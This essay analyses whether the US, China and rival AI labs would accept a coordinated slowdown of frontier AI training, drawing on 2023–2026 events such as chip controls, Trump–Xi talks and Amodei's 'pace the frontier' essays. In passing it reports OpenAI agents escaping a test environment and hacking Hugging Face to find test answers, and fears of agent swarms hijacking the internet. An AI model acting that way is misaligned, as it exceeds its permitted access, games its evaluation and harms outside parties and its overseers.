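DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. According to the company's technical report, the run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on the whole cluster. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about

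6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek-V3 used about 16 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, yet it did better than the original GPT-4 on many common tests. A limit set at GPT-4's compute would have allowed it.

Chinese labs surpassed GPT-4 despite the export controls, though the controls may well have delayed them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

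Washington has since loosened some controls and tightened others. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a contributor describes a partial truce in which the United States eased its controls on chips such as Nvidia's H200, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending American policy, so he may have overstated China's lag, but the low number of orders fits the worry that chip controls would push Beijing to make its own.

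The rental loophole, which the Future of Life Institute had pointed out in April 2023, stayed open longer. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against data centers abroad that rent to Chinese customers. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that the new rule requires American licences for advanced chips going to data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

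### From two years to three months

Recent estimates of the Chinese lag are much shorter than the two or three years that Toner, Xiao and Ding reported in 2023. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, uses benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare the best closed models that the public can use with the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) makes a similar comparison for hacking ability.

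| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023 | Chinese and American language models | 2 to 3 years, at least |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and the best public closed models | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, and the best public closed models | About 6 months |

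Raschka's three-month figure is roughly how long ago the leading closed models reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's current scores. It isn't quite the gap between the two countries, because it leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private and unreleased models from both countries. If American labs' unreleased models are u months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese labs' are v months ahead of theirs, the real gap is 3 + u − v months. If u is six and v is two, the gap is seven months.

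Benchmarks are an imperfect measure of the lag because developers can tune a model to the popular tests, and the lag evidently varies from one skill to another. A lab can also stay close behind by learning from the leader's published work and from its models' answers, so a three-month gap is weak evidence of how fast Chinese labs would move without American progress to follow.

Even with these doubts, the case against an American pause is much stronger than it was. If the American lead is three months, a six-month pause would put China ahead unless Chinese labs slowed to less than half their old pace. The same pause would shrink a seven-month lead to one month.

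In a joint pause, neither country gains on the other, whatever the gap between them. A short gap may even make agreement easier, because China would not be promising to stay years behind and the United States would have less of a lead to protect. But a short gap also makes cheating more attractive. A developer that starts three months behind and keeps working in secret at its old pace would draw level in three months, so inspectors would have less time to find it than if the gap were two years.

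Whether China's gain from a pause would do more harm than the pause would prevent is still a matter of judgment. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. That is more concrete than anything Schmidt or Petre offered in 2023, but it leaves out the chance that a more advanced American model does something worse.

### Chinese officials on loss of control

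Some official Chinese language is now close to what the letter's supporters were saying. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

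On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation on AI and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The agency was one of the seven that had issued the 2023 rules. The life cycle presumably includes training, which the earlier rules mostly did not cover. But a safety standard can govern how a lab trains a model without limiting how powerful the model may be.

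Other Chinese statements from the same weeks put growth first. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged governments to encourage their use in industry, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He also opposed restrictions that hold AI back "because of one concern or another" and wanted regulators to focus on making systems trustworthy, according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). Gao advises the government and does not speak for it, but his remarks are the clearest Chinese rejection of a slowdown itself.

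The Chinese government's own objection was narrower. In September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and the use of data centers abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants to dominate AI technology, and points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post like White House policy.

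The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gathered three researchers to respond. One of them, Xiang Ligang, noted that Amodei accepted that pacing AI would eventually require Chinese cooperation, yet wanted restrictions to slow China down and widen the American lead. This complaint is about the terms, and a government could make it whether it would refuse any slowdown or accept a fair one.

American politicians were meanwhile repeating the argument of 2023. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), another Global Times report, quotes Chinese experts who thought Johnson and Amodei both wanted to contain China. If China's leaders believe that, they will probably discount even a sincere American proposal to slow down.

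### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI in 2026. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries would hold a dialogue on the subject, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

On a visit to Washington in September, Xi said that both countries had the ability and responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control". Trump had written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails. The two leaders agreed to set up a channel to handle AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

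Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

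In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told the leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" ("super intelligence", his preferred name for AI). The Chinese foreign ministry said Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and its account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

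Bessent gave more detail the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements concern how militaries use finished models, so a lab could comply with them while training the most powerful system it could afford. None of these accounts of the 2026 meetings mentions a limit on training.

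Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they set no deadlines or common risk limits. Not signing doesn't show that Washington or Beijing opposes all restraint, since the two had already agreed on incident alerts between themselves. It is also poor evidence of how either would respond to a proposal that did set limits.

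China signed the declaration that 28 countries agreed to in Britain in November 2023, and another at a Paris summit in February 2025 that the United States refused to sign. In 2026 China and 28 other countries also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) calls it a rival governance body. Beijing seems to like international rules on AI when it has a large part in writing them, but it has not yet accepted one that would stop a Chinese training run.

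### Racing alone or waiting for an offer

China's conduct since 2023 suggests that it regulates what AI tells the public and how people use it, but otherwise develops AI as fast as its chips allow. Its 2023 rules exempted private research, Baidu trained a stronger model while its chatbot waited for approval, and no Chinese authority has capped training since.

A country that is behind has little reason to cap its own AI training alone, and the American government has not capped training either. The lack of a Chinese limit is evidence that Beijing is not frightened enough to stop unilaterally, but it is much weaker evidence about what Beijing would do if the United States stopped too.

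The more hopeful reading is that China would accept a limit that bound the United States equally. Its supporters can cite Xi's calls for coordination, the *Qiushi* essay, and the exchange of export controls, in which each government relaxed restrictions that hurt the other. The delay to Ernie Bot suggests that Beijing could make its companies obey a limit if it agreed to one.

Xi's speeches are weak evidence of China's intentions because, while Trump rejects regulation, Xi can call for coordination without much risk that Washington will agree. The country that is behind also has a selfish reason to favour a ceiling on AI capability. If the two countries set one just above the best American model, American labs would have to stop almost at once, while Chinese labs could continue for about three months before reaching it. China's acceptance would then be weaker evidence that it fears AI, though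 the ceiling could still work.

In 2023 Hinton thought the American and Chinese governments should be able to agree on preventing an AI takeover, and critics were equally sure that China would never stop. Neither view has been tested, because no American government has offered China an agreement to limit AI development.

### An offer that would test it

The offer would have to come from the US government, since a chief executive cannot bind his rivals or the Pentagon. Washington could propose that after a certain date no company, agency or military in the US or China would train a model above a set compute limit, and that each country would let the other's inspectors into its largest data centers. That limit would have to fall over time, because DeepSeek-V3 showed how much a lab can do with a fraction of GPT-4's compute.

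Chips would be the hardest part to negotiate. Amodei combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls, and Beijing attacked the controls. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss an offer as containment if Washington promised to add no new controls while inspections went well and to ease the existing ones in stages. But China would keep any chips it had bought if it later walked out, so the United States would give up some of its power to prevent a Chinese training run in return for a better chance of detecting one.

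If Beijing refused equal terms, the critics would have their first direct evidence that China would carry on regardless of what America offered. If it accepted the ceiling but refused inspectors, the obstacle would be verification, perhaps only at military sites. A signature alone would prove little, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it, but it would mean more if American inspectors were counting chips in a Chinese data center a few months later.

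The governments could also start smaller, with each giving the other a list of its ten largest AI data centers and allowing a visit to one of them. This would show whether either country is willing to accept inspection, and it would not restrict anyone's training. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. After Trump's speech in Shenzhen, such a proposal looks at least as likely to fail in Washington as in Beijing.

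## Would rival companies stop if the others did?

For three years after the letter, no AI company proposed a limit on training to its rivals. Many critics thought competition made this inevitable, even if company leaders privately wanted to stop. Their claim is hard to test because a company's behavior while its rivals are racing is little evidence of what it would do if they stopped. In both payoff tables, a lab that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

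### The six months after the letter

The labs' apparent restraint in the summer of 2023 is little evidence of whether they would accept a pause that required them to give something up. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and no lab released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 before the proposed six months ran out. But OpenAI had only just launched GPT-4 and was busy adding to it, so it would probably have had no larger run under way in April even without the letter, and would have given up nothing by waiting. Google announced in May that it was already training Gemini, and later presented the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most tests. By November Altman was telling the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5.

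The labs never made the joint promise that the Future of Life Institute had proposed in its FAQ. But in July 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, accepted a set of safeguards that the Biden White House had brokered. Some of the safeguards called for outside oversight, without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account. So competitors could make a joint promise once a government had brought them together, though this one required little of them, since none had to train less.

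Elon Musk signed the letter in March 2023 and announced xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, in July. He had registered the company in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter. Nobody else had paused, so Musk had no agreement to break, and his conduct does not show that the letter's supporters would have broken one. xAI's first model, Grok, came out that November and was weaker than GPT-4, so he could have built it without exceeding the letter's limit. His case does suggest that a company, like a country, may favour a pause because it is behind.

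### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. A week later, employees of the leading labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints a letter whose signatories wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Their one request was for the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately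 slow automated AI research.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted a pause to be possible later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and reported that "they don't want a pause".

| | The 2023 letter | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|
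| Who signed | More than 31,000 people, most of them outside the leading labs | More than 1,300 employees of the leading labs |
| Who should act | The labs, or governments if the labs failed | The US government, working with other countries |
| What they should do | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Develop the means to slow AI down |
| When | At once, for at least six months | No date |
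| What outsiders would check | The pause, by some unstated method | Nothing yet, since methods of checking are part of the request |

The 2023 signatories wanted the labs to stop first while society built tools for slowing AI development, whereas the employees wanted the tools built first. If labs won't stop because they mistrust each other, the employees' order makes more sense, because no lab has to stop before it can check on the others. But it also lets every lab keep training until the tools are ready, and the employees set no deadline for that.

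*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the first day's list, records 1,134 signatures by that evening, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 on 2 August, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival lab. Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders signed for Anthropic. Other signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

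Most of their colleagues did not sign. According to a first-day count that thezvi quotes, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Musk's company was "conspicuously missing". If a pause depends on every leading lab taking part, the absence of one company matters more than another thousand signatures from Anthropic would.

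Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The statement is therefore better evidence of what the companies were willing to accept, and less of a revolt by worried staff, than it first appears. OpenAI endorsed it cautiously, writing that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". It had written something similar before the 2023 letter, and the institute replied then that the point was now.

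Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He objected to phrases such as "may need" and doubted that better security or oversight could contain an AI that was improving itself. thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it for the signatures. The signatories held a wide range of views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". They agreed that the option should exist but might well disagree about when to use it.

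### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the companies should slow down now, for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, and at Hugging Face a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines.

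He was careful to add that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
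3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. They would examine how it trains models as well as the finished products, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. This would address the critics' point in 2023 that nobody outside the labs was inspecting training runs. Evaluators inside OpenAI in April 2023 could have told the public whether it was holding back or just between projects. But they would have been there at OpenAI's invitation, which it could have withdrawn.

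Amodei thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His objection to the 2023 pause was about whether it was desirable, so it would hold even if governments could have enforced a pause perfectly.

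Sam Altman replied the same day and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk also agreed with Amodei, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, counts leaders at Google among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were not persuaded. They had played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). A company could commit to evaluators on its own, but a limit on speed had to wait for the others.

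A coordinated slowdown also faced a possible legal obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release better products more slowly might be one. Amodei therefore asked Washington for a waiver. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, over an alleged agreement to slow down (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, 2026). According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, quoting Amodei's remark that coordination would require a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

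The complaint is only an allegation and may fail, but it points to a problem with the institute's 2023 proposal that all the labs promise to pause at once. Without the government's permission, that promise might have been illegal. It suits the companies to insist that they need Washington, but the legal risk also gives them a legitimate reason to say so.

### "Self-policing"

President Donald Trump rejected an AI slowdown two days after the essay appeared. When reporters in Ireland asked him about the essay, he said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would never happen, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

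David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He repeated this in a Bloomberg interview, which 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) summarises. He said companies have a basic duty to make their products safe, and the labs seemed to be bargaining over that duty to get an antitrust waiver. He thought the threat of lawsuits should keep them careful, and he was open to rules on transparency and independent audits.

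Sacks had a point about the dangers that come from a company's own models. Axios reported that Altman told interviewers the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. A lab that thinks its next model might get out of control has a reason to wait whatever its rivals do, and OpenAI evidently survived a temporary pause.

His advice does much less to reduce the danger from everyone else's models. Suppose four labs each have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5 percent. If one lab stops, the chance falls to 14.3 percent. But if the other three then hurry to win its customers and their individual risk rises from 5 to 6.6 percent, the total returns to 18.5 percent, and the lab that stopped has lost its business without reducing the overall risk. A lab that expects this can refuse to stop first even if it sincerely wants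 to stop.

On 29 September Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed his one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but no limit on training. Amodei called the accord "a start".

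The accord, like the 2023 commitments, relies on outside scrutiny and moral pressure. Even so, less than three weeks after Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, five other companies had accepted some version of the idea, including two whose chief executives thought the alarm exaggerated. Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top", his term for companies copying one another's safety practices, and this looks like a modest example. But letting evaluators in is a small sacrifice compared with holding back a model, and nobody has yet shown that if one company held back a model, its rivals would do the same.

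### The order against Claude Fable

The same administration had already forced one company's models off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Nolan reports that both models were then unavailable to everyone for several weeks to comply with export controls. Presumably Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

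Soon afterwards, officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to delay the full launch and split the model into restricted tiers.

The American government has shown that it can take a finished model away from its users, evidently without a new AI law. It also held back the main rival on similar grounds, which is roughly what the labs say they would need before slowing down. In 2023 Pichai could reasonably doubt that anyone could stop his competitors, but by the summer of 2026 officials had restricted two of the country's most advanced developers.

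The order restricted who could use two models that Anthropic had already finished training, which is still different from stopping a training run. Officials knew about the models because Anthropic had announced them, whereas a lab could keep a forbidden run secret. Export controls also restrict only what reaches foreigners, so a government would probably need some other legal authority to stop an American company from training a model for Americans. Nolan describes an administration restricting and releasing models with few rules and little transparency. A company paused in that way would not know what it had to do to resume.

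Even with those limits, the episode weakens the claim that the US government has no power over American labs. It had the means to hold back a model when it was worried about national security. When the labs asked for help with a slowdown three months later, Trump refused and promised that he would "never stifle" the technology, but a later president could decide differently.

### Whether the pledges would survive the money

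Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives push companies into a race to the bottom, but concludes that someone other than Amodei should be in charge of slowing it. He writes that the development of any new technology "bends toward money". When Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. A leading company has an interest in everyone keeping their current positions. Karpf's objection is to self-regulation, so it strengthens the case for outside enforcement.

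Sceptics could point to several events on the day of the White House accord. Basu describes OpenAI launching a range of products meant to make AI more independent in everyday life. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in the meantime from private investors, who would also expect a return.

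OpenAI has pledged in its safety policies to pause development if a model reaches the highest level of risk, which it calls "critical", until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face breach may have met that threshold. When Nolan wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, though it had shut down and locked away the research model involved. Altman also described a pause in training. These steps were some of what the policy required, but outsiders could not tell whether they were enough. Because OpenAI decides for itself whether the pledge applies, it would be hard for anyone else to show that the company had broken it.

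At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*. Six weeks is half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind. The company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety, alignment and monitoring work, and trying out a 14-day wait before letting a newly trained model help build the next one.

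That counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' claim, that no company in this market can hold back at all. It is weak evidence about longer pauses, because many large engineering projects are accidentally delayed by six weeks. Outsiders also can't tell whether the run would have begun in November, just as they couldn't tell what OpenAI was planning in April 2023. Anthropic says evaluators are now working inside the company, and they could usefully report this sort of information.

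### A plan or a reason to continue

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and pace frontier development as a whole. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

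A week later, on 6 December, he qualified this. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support a verifiable global pause that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). Such a pause would remove his worry about authoritarian states. His other two reasons would still apply, so either he thinks the extra time would be worth more than the lost benefits, or he does not expect to have to choose. He thought such an agreement was very unlikely and doubted that it could last. According to *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026), he preferred a mix of measures to slow AI everywhere, including national regulation, export controls on chips and limits on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

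Some of the industry's leaders have changed their objection since 2023. Hoffman had mocked the idea that people would stop because of a letter, and Altman had complained that the letter lacked nuance. By late 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk were all asking for a slower pace, but said nobody could slow down alone. Pichai had said much the same in 2023, so Google's position has hardly changed, and Huang and Zuckerberg have not joined the call. Executives who would not stop training for six months now support taking more care between models, a smaller request that is easier to agree to. On an actual halt, the position in Amodei's essay is still close to that of the 2023 critics.

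His condition can be read as a plan. A lab in an assurance game wants to stop if the others do, so it makes sense for it to say so publicly, let inspectors in and help build a system for checking the others. Anthropic has done some of each. In June, Olson and Schechner reported that it was planning talks with policymakers and researchers about a verification system. There may also be an opportunity outside Washington. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's G20 presidency next year to seek an agreement on AI safety, and Amodei has backed him.

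The promise can equally be read as a reason to continue. Its condition depends on Washington and Beijing, and Amodei himself expects it not to be met. Anthropic will almost certainly never have to keep the promise, but can meanwhile use it to justify every new model. Amodei's call for tighter chip controls, whatever its merits, has already given Beijing a reason to dismiss his proposals as containment. On this reading, apart from the occasional delay, Anthropic behaves much as it would have if it had said "impossible" instead of "not alone".

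A company's statement that it would stop if its rivals did can't establish its sincerity, because a cynical company would say the same. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sincere lab would postpone a major training run half the time and a cynical one a tenth of the time. If Anthropic postponed a run, someone who had put even odds on its sincerity should move to five to one in favor. If a cynical lab would postpone four times in ten, perhaps to please regulators before a share sale, the odds should rise only to five to four.

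Amodei could make the condition easier to judge by publishing which training runs Anthropic would stop, whose inspectors it would trust, and which rivals would have to join. "Global" is a poor term because some country will always be missing, which gives any company that wants to continue an excuse to do so.
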